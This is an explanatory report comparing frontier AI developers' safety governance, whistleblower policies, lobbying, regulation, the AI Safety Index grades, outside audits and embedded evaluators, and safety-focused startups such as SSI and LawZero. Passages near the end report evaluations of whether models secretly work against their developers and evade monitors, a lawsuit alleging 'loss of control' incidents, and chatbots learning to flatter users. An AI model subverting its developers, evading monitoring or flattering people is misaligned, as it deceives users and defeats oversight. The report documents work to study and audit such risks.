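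The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a more unusual arrangement, has five members who own no stake in Anthropic, and existing members choose new ones. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, the Trust would gain the power to appoint and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. It also receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. But it can't veto a launch directly. It would have to appoint directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, which could take longer than the launch itself. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement.

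OpenAI's board has the more direct power on paper. The framework lets the board reverse management's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. However, management can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or decide without it. The Future of Life Institute recommended ending management's power to overrule the group.

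OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days. Directors with the legal power to stop a chief executive may be unable to do so if staff and investors side with him. Anthropic's directors or trustees could face the same problem, and nobody outside the company has seen them try to stop a launch.

Outside pressure has sometimes worked better. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its non-profit's control of the business. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. Under a revised restructuring completed in October 2025, the non-profit kept control and received shares then worth about $130 billion. Those shares give the non-profit a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, although it must spend its money on charitable purposes.

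Google DeepMind's arrangements have become harder to follow. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils that would review decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The Institute couldn't tell which body, if any, could halt a deployment without the approval of Google's executives. Google DeepMind may still use the same councils, but outsiders no longer have a named council whose approval they can ask about.

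Legal form matters less than it seems to. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake, not customers or the public, can sue if the directors neglect the public benefit. A company can also give up the status. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024, but still described itself as one in court filings until May 2025.

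### Policies for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a developer has broken a promise. The Institute gave each of nine developers' whistleblowing policies a score out of 10, based on criteria such as anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and how the company investigates complaints.

| Developer | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
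| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral (each) | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai (each) | 0 |

The totals for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are too close to rank them confidently, but the details differ in ways that would matter to employees. Anthropic lets people report a breach of its safety framework anonymously and keep exchanging messages with investigators. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, while the Institute found neither deadline at Anthropic. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy. None of the nine publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them, so outsiders can't tell whether employees trust the system enough to use it.

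Meta's score shows why a company's policy needs to be compared with its conduct. Meta promises not to retaliate, but it has gone to arbitration to enforce an agreement that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from criticising it. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her memoir is mostly about Facebook's earlier conduct rather than AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta might well conclude from her case that criticising the company is risky.

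Other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, but the company said the reason was sexual discrimination. An engineer at Google DeepMind claims that Google dismissed him unfairly for protesting against its work for the Israeli military, but Google denies his claim. In another case against Google, a judge rejected all of a former employee's claims, including one about whistleblowing. An accusation of retaliation isn't enough to count against a developer. The Institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but a clean record means little if a company's employees have no safe way to complain.

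### Lobbying

A developer's political activity is a useful check on its stated aims. Lawmakers can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty for every developer, which would remove the disadvantage that companies say they would face if they stopped alone. If a developer cites this disadvantage and then fights rules that would also bind its competitors, its complaint looks less sincere.

In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to require licences and outside audits for powerful AI, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, took no public position on its successor, SB 53, and endorsed a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315, in 2026. Its co-founder Greg Brockman also helped set up Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million to fight "burdensome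 regulation", including compulsory safety testing before release. OpenAI says that it does not directly fund such groups, which is a fair distinction, although Brockman is one of the people who run the company.

Anthropic has supported more of these laws. It endorsed SB 53 and SB 315 and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. It objected to SB 1047 at first, then cautiously supported it after lawmakers amended it. In 2025 the company opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, though it said later that year that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

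Google and Meta lobbied against SB 1047, and trade groups they belong to opposed SB 315. A trade group's opposition is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own letter, since a member may disagree with the group on a particular bill, though a company that disagreed strongly could say so publicly.

Support for regulation can be self-interested too. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that some large companies exaggerate extreme risks to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors. Anthropic would also find it relatively easy to comply with a law that requires what it already does. Its support would be more convincing for a rule that forced it to change its conduct, such as a binding condition for a pause. A developer that cares about safety can also oppose a bill because it thinks the bill is badly written, and it could show good faith by proposing a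 better version.

### What the law now requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly identify the developers they cover by the computing power used to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue. A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, just below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above California's threshold as well. (The estimate needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.)

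| Rules | Whom they cover | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; the duty to publish a framework applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | Publish a framework, review it every year, report on new models | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
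| Illinois, SB 315 (passed by the legislature in 2026) | – | Similar framework and reporting duties, an anonymous channel for employees | – |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Models presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, whatever the developer's revenue | Assess and reduce risks, report to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

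Developers must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to do this, and those that don't must do it another way.

The size thresholds can exempt developers that have raised a lot of money but sell nothing. SSI, for example, could use the billions it has raised to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but it would not have to publish a framework in California unless it had $500 million in revenue. The exemption spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

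These rules also make a framework weaker evidence that a developer takes safety seriously. Anthropic wrote one in 2023, when no law required it, but a large developer that publishes one in California today may only be avoiding a fine. Yearly reviews and explanations of changes are weaker evidence for the same reason. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons, so it can no longer quietly replace "would" with "may".

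SB 53 could also encourage vague promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and can lower that risk by promising very little. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for the largest developers, at about 0.01% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Europe's maximum fine is far larger. At 3% of annual revenue, it would be almost $1 billion for a company with $33 billion in revenue, which Anthropic earned in nine months of 2026.

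California's law and the EU's Code both let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. A developer could go beyond the law by publishing the probability it would accept, explaining how it estimates each model's risk, and giving someone other than the chief executive the power to stop a release that exceeds that limit.

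## Published scorecards and outside audits

Few customers or job applicants have time to read nine developers' system cards, safety frameworks and incident reports. A *scorecard* spares them some of this reading by grading several developers against one list of criteria, mostly from public information. This makes the developers easy to compare, but the graders have to take much of what developers tell them on trust. In an *audit*, outsiders check a developer's claims with access to information that isn't public.

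### How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The July 2026 edition is the fourth, and no winter 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. The Institute produced the July grades in four steps:

1. Staff chose nine companies, mainly by how well their models ranked in April on Arena, a public leaderboard. They also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.
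2. They gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its models. They also sent out a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.
3. Seven outside experts in machine learning or governance received the evidence, sorted into six domains. Each expert graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains closest to his or her own field.
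4. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. One might base a governance grade mainly on who can dismiss the chief executive, and another on how the company treats whistleblowers. This lets an expert ignore an impressive policy that makes no difference in practice. But outsiders can't reproduce the grades, because the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. A published C could mean that every reviewer gave the company a C, or that half gave it an A and half an F.

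The grading scales describe absolute standards, so a company can beat all its rivals and still get a poor grade. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes one reviewer with very high standards, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on the previous edition. He wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, the level he says nuclear reactors must meet.

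### The grades of July 2026

| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
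| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

(AFP's news report on the Index swaps Z.ai and DeepSeek, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.)

Anthropic has the highest letter grade in every domain, though it ties with OpenAI in two of them. About 60% of the difference between their grades comes from governance and information sharing. In risk assessment, the domain that covers tests of models, the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead because it tested for a wider range of risks and used more varied outside testers. This evidence therefore gives a reader who cares mainly about testing little reason to prefer Anthropic.

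Existential safety is the weakest domain. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling much more capable AI, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers ranked the three leaders above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers.

The current-harms domain combines standard safety tests of models with the companies' records of incidents and military work. xAI failed this domain after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to mass-produce sexual images of children. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, Claude. Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used Claude in the strike,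 but that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition: OpenAI's from C+ to C, Z.ai's from D to D-, and xAI's and DeepSeek's from D to F. Meta's rose from D to D+. Some of these changes could be trivial. A C+ requires 2.3 points, so OpenAI's score may have dropped by as little as 0.02. Since the previous edition, the Institute has also added the indicators on incidents and military use, and a new reviewer has joined the panel, so a grade could change even if the company's conduct did not.

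### What happens when the weights change

All six domains count equally towards the overall score. Readers may want to give existential safety more weight or ignore it, depending on whether they consider loss of control by far the greatest danger or far-fetched. They can recalculate the score with their own weights from the letter grades that the Future of Life Institute publishes for each domain.

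Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. OpenAI's average 2.10. Both averages are below the published scores of 2.66 and 2.28 because the letter grades are rounded down. For example, a domain score of 2.69 becomes a C+, which converts back to 2.3. The rounding also slightly widens the gap between the two companies, from 0.38 to 0.45.

Now let existential safety make up half of the total, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. Anthropic gets 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 14.0 = 2.05, and OpenAI gets 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 11.3 = 1.78. The gap shrinks to 0.27, but the order stays the same. More generally, if existential safety has weight *w*, the gap is

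(1 − *w*) × 0.54,

since the two companies tie on existential safety and Anthropic leads by an average of 0.54 in the other domains. Ignoring existential safety altogether makes Anthropic's lead larger.

No weighting of the letter grades puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, or Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, because neither has a better grade in any domain than the company ranked above it. The unrounded scores could put OpenAI first if risk assessment counted for nearly everything. People who dispute the order of the top three therefore have to dispute the grades.

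The order lower in the ranking is much less secure. If current harms made up half of the total, Alibaba Cloud would score 1.09, Z.ai 1.02 and Meta 0.91, so both Chinese companies would overtake Meta. One reason for Meta's D- on current harms is a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety.

The published scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by only 0.01, and averaging their letter grades reverses their order. One reviewer could easily have changed the order. For example, if five reviewers had graded risk assessment and one had raised Alibaba Cloud from an F to a D-, its overall score would have risen by 0.7 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.02.

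### Why scorecards disagree

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scored companies on how well they were working to avert catastrophe. Its criteria had fixed weights, so readers could see how much each one contributed to a company's score and object to a particular weight. Stein-Perlman last updated it on 15 September 2025, before Mythos, Astra and the break-ins of 2026, so its scores are no longer a guide to which developer is safer, though its criteria can still be useful.

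The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a research centre at Stanford, has a narrower scope and grades companies on what they disclose about how they build and distribute models. Its most recent edition, from December 2025, includes a separate report on each company. For instance, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's disclosures about the programs that collect its training data from the web, including whether website owners can identify them and opt out. A newspaper would find this useful, but it has almost no bearing on whether Claude could help someone make a pathogen. A developer could also score well by fully describing careless practices, so a good result here wouldn't contradict a bad one in the AI Safety Index.

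Scorecards that seem to cover the same subject can disagree too. OpenAI came first when Wang and colleagues scored companies on their promises to the White House, while Anthropic came first in the Safety Index. The promises didn't cover who controls the company, and Anthropic's largest lead over OpenAI is in governance. In 2025, SaferAI scored Meta's safety framework one percentage point above Google DeepMind's, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind the better grade. Meta had changed its framework between the two assessments, and the reviewers could use their own judgement, whereas SaferAI scored 65 separate criteria.

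Tests of the models themselves can produce a different ranking again. Reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud's results on standard safety benchmarks were stronger than expected, although the company published so little about its dangerous-capability tests that it failed risk assessment. Good benchmark results are a reason to worry less about ordinary use of a model, but they aren't much evidence about rare disasters. Ren and colleagues also found that many safety benchmarks largely measure capability. One reviewer for the Safety Index dismissed passing such benchmarks as "basic functionality".

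Scorecards may agree because they use the same evidence. The Safety Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, and its list of safety research from AI Lab Watch. If Stein-Perlman left a paper off that list, the Institute's reviewers may have missed it too. Because of this overlap, two scorecards that both rank Anthropic first are not independent evidence that it leads.

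### What the graders cannot see

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Its scorecard may also miss differences in safety culture, such as whether engineers feel free to stop a dangerous test or would lose their jobs for it.

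Graders who rely on public information tend to reward disclosure. If two developers run the same tests and only one describes them, that one will get the better grade. This gives companies a reason to spend money on reports when it might have gone to safety work. xAI returned the survey for every earlier edition but not for this one. Its fall to an F may be partly due to missing answers rather than worse practice, although its record on current harms was bad enough to lower the grade anyway.

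The Index's evidence also ends on 3 June, so OpenAI's C and Anthropic's C+ do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's break-ins or the training pauses that followed. A customer who consulted the Index in November would have missed much of the best evidence about both companies.

The Institute's opinions influence the choice of indicators. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Cumming's page lists that statement among the Institute's projects, and a careful developer could think such a ban unworkable. The seven-member panel also includes people who campaign on AI, such as Sneha Revanur, whose organisation, Encode, advocates regulation. This doesn't make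 the grades wrong, but a panel less worried about extreme risks would probably have given different ones.

AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, after coming last, objected that the Index's criteria don't suit its way of developing models. Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which Mistral can hardly do with open weights. But Mistral could have published a safety framework or answered the survey without closing its models. Z.ai, which also releases weights, answered the survey.

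Comparisons with Chinese companies are also difficult because American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies respond more to regulators. Those regulators can require a security assessment before a product launches and fine companies up to 5% of turnover. The Institute gives its reviewers a summary of these rules so they don't mistake a different system for an absence of safety work. However, no binding Chinese rule explicitly covers extreme risks from frontier models, so the difference in regulation can't explain all of the low grades.

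Finally, the Institute chooses companies by capability, so SSI and LawZero have no grade at all.

### What an audit adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could check what a scorecard can't. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

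Such an audit is broader than external testing. A tester may find that a model is good at hacking, whereas an auditor would also ask whether the developer then followed its own framework, whether a thief could copy the weights, and what the model was doing inside the company before release. The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

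Auditors can be more confident in some conclusions than in others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit can establish.

| Level | What the auditors rely on and can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on the company's information; conclusions mostly about one system | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
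| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take even less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even a good audit at one of the first two levels could therefore miss a determined fraud, but it would still be a big improvement on a scorecard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, among other things, records of how a company divides its computing power. With those records, an auditor could have established how much of the promised 20% OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

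They also want audit findings to expire, because a conclusion about a model may no longer hold within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as governance periodically, return after a major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically.

For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A later Anthropic report, on the risk from AI that automates research, relied heavily on evidence the company kept private, including a survey of how its staff use models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on private evidence, but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report.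 Reviews like these catch weak arguments, but an outsider who sees mainly what the company supplies can't be sure that nothing important is missing.

Better access won't fix a bad test, either. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings researchers tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, expects evaluations to become less accurate as systems grow more complex. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran its tests honestly and still not know whether the model is safe.

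### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for the most favourable deal. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. They propose an oversight body, like the one for the accountants of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if the industry adopted the proposal, though it would be hard to write a good plan for auditing without people who have tried it.

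How to pay for outside audits is still unresolved. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR is in a stronger financial position than most auditors, having reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It still depends on developers for access, so money alone doesn't make it independent.

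Developers also worry about their secrets, with some reason. Evaluators may work for several competitors, and small non-profits are easier to hack than large companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some publicly available models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The law may eventually require some outside audits. The Future of Life Institute notes that SB 315, the Illinois bill, requires independent audits. For now, the main promises are voluntary. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In the White House accord later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

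### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture was an odd choice because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

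The arrangement also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own requirements. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic said in October that evaluators should have no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has enough other clients to survive without Anthropic, but it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a business partner.

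METR's arrangement is much better. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, although Anthropic says it will try to share design details when there is a strong enough reason. To prevent leaks, the six can't share what they see even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

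Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can demand cuts in a few categories fixed in advance, and if METR thinks a cut is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. These terms improved during negotiations. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

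Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they can challenge. Only METR has top-tier access so far. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

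METR has since published two reviews of that report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it is unclear whether it used the new access for either. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before it made its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could read internal code, but OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the laptops they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

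In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to. Even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI needed to make clear what its staff could safely share.

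On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. California had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table lists the terms, with a dash where they are not established.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, team of six | Two reports, subject to cuts of confidential information |
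| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing on results for models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | – | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These are serious technical projects. Apollo, for instance, will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The last two concern activity inside the company, which outsiders almost never see.

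Apollo also has better publication terms than the researchers had in the summer. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. But the terms restrict what Apollo can publish from interviews. If an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning from a monitor, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip but makes it hard to publish something that only one frightened employee knows.

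In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of access like an employee's, but OpenAI's evaluators are there for limited projects, can't read the company's internal chat, and can speak only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is a central purpose of an audit. METR's project is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed. All three of the researchers who were dismissed said the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

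OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer placements to follow, and says they support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can plausibly meet it without keeping Altman's promise. Short projects are a reasonable way to begin when nobody has settled how embedded evaluation should work. But Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI can't easily argue that such access is impractical.

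By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, METR's placement at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2, because METR can examine practices across the company and doesn't need permission to publish. OpenAI's four projects look more like AAL-1, with unusually good access to particular systems. These comparisons are rough, since nobody has formally assigned either company a level. Anthropic has kept its September promise better so far, but the terms of METR's placement will matter most when METR finds something that Anthropic would rather keep private.

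## Smaller safety-focused developers held to the same criteria

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), LawZero and Conjecture all name safety as their main purpose. The kinds of evidence used to judge the large developers can also show whether these three are more careful than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### SSI and the model expected in August

Ilya Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, they planned to skip ordinary products and sell nothing until they had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. SSI then had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals,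 before entering the office.

SSI has been just as quiet about its work. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that SSI had published no research after two years. For a long time its website offered little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Investors valued the company at $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion in 2025, although it had no revenue or product.

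In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to give it access to new chips that should increase its computing power about tenfold. Nvidia had first obtained "rare access" to SSI's research, according to their joint press release, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). This suggests that the research impressed a knowledgeable investor, but it is weak evidence about safety, since Nvidia makes money when SSI trains bigger models.

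In early August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just got access to the year's most important new model. He didn't name it, but people guessed that it was SSI's. Globes expected a launch within days.

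SSI doesn't seem to have released the model by early December, and no system card, test results or safety framework has appeared. The company may have found a safety problem, the model may have been disappointing, or Baker may have been wrong about the date. Holding back a first model for safety while investors wait would be strong evidence that the company takes safety seriously, but SSI would have to say that this was the reason and preferably let someone confirm it.

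Most current models keep the same weights after training, however much they read in a conversation. Experts cited by Globes thought SSI had found a way to update its model's weights as the model reads. They expected this to make the model safer, although they weren't certain that SSI had succeeded in building a safer AI. If this rumour is true, tests before release would cover only the model's starting weights. Two customers could end up with models that behave differently, and SSI would need to keep testing both.

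Releasing a model before superintelligence would depart from the original plan, but not necessarily in bad faith. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. This is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment and, like that argument, is convenient for a company whose investors want a product.

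### LawZero's plan for an AI without goals

LawZero has published much more. Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to LawZero (2026).

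Bengio thinks current training methods can give AI systems goals that nobody chose. Models learn to imitate people, who want things, and then training rewards them for answers that people approve of. LawZero's alternative, called "Scientist AI", would estimate how likely statements are to be true without caring what happens as a result. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three stages:

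1. Software separates facts from claims in the training material. If a newspaper wrote that a dam is safe, the system records that the newspaper wrote this, with the date and source. It records as fact only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations.
2. A "Predictor" learns to estimate the probability of statements. It treats "the dam is safe" as an unknown that might explain the newspaper's claim, alongside other explanations, such as the dam's owner having paid for the article. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements and the Predictor judges each of them.
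3. Ordinary, inspectable code decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor itself as a guardrail, asking how likely the answer is to cause a specified harm.

Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, a property that Bengio and colleagues call "consequence invariance". A chatbot that is rewarded when users approve can learn to flatter them. The Predictor's training depends only on a fixed set of data, so it would not reward flattery. Developers could still add later observations to the data for a new training run.

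The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of saying nothing. If *p* is the estimated probability of harm after an answer and *q* the probability after silence, the system withholds the answer when

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] > *α*,

where *α* is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the probability of harm is 3% with the answer and 1% without it. The left-hand side is about 1.12, so the system would withhold the answer if *α* were 1 and release it if *α* were 1.5.

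The main safety result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, the paper sorts all possible Predictors into groups with about the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most 0.1%. If *C* were 500,000 with the same *R*, the limit would be 50%, which is too high to be reassuring.

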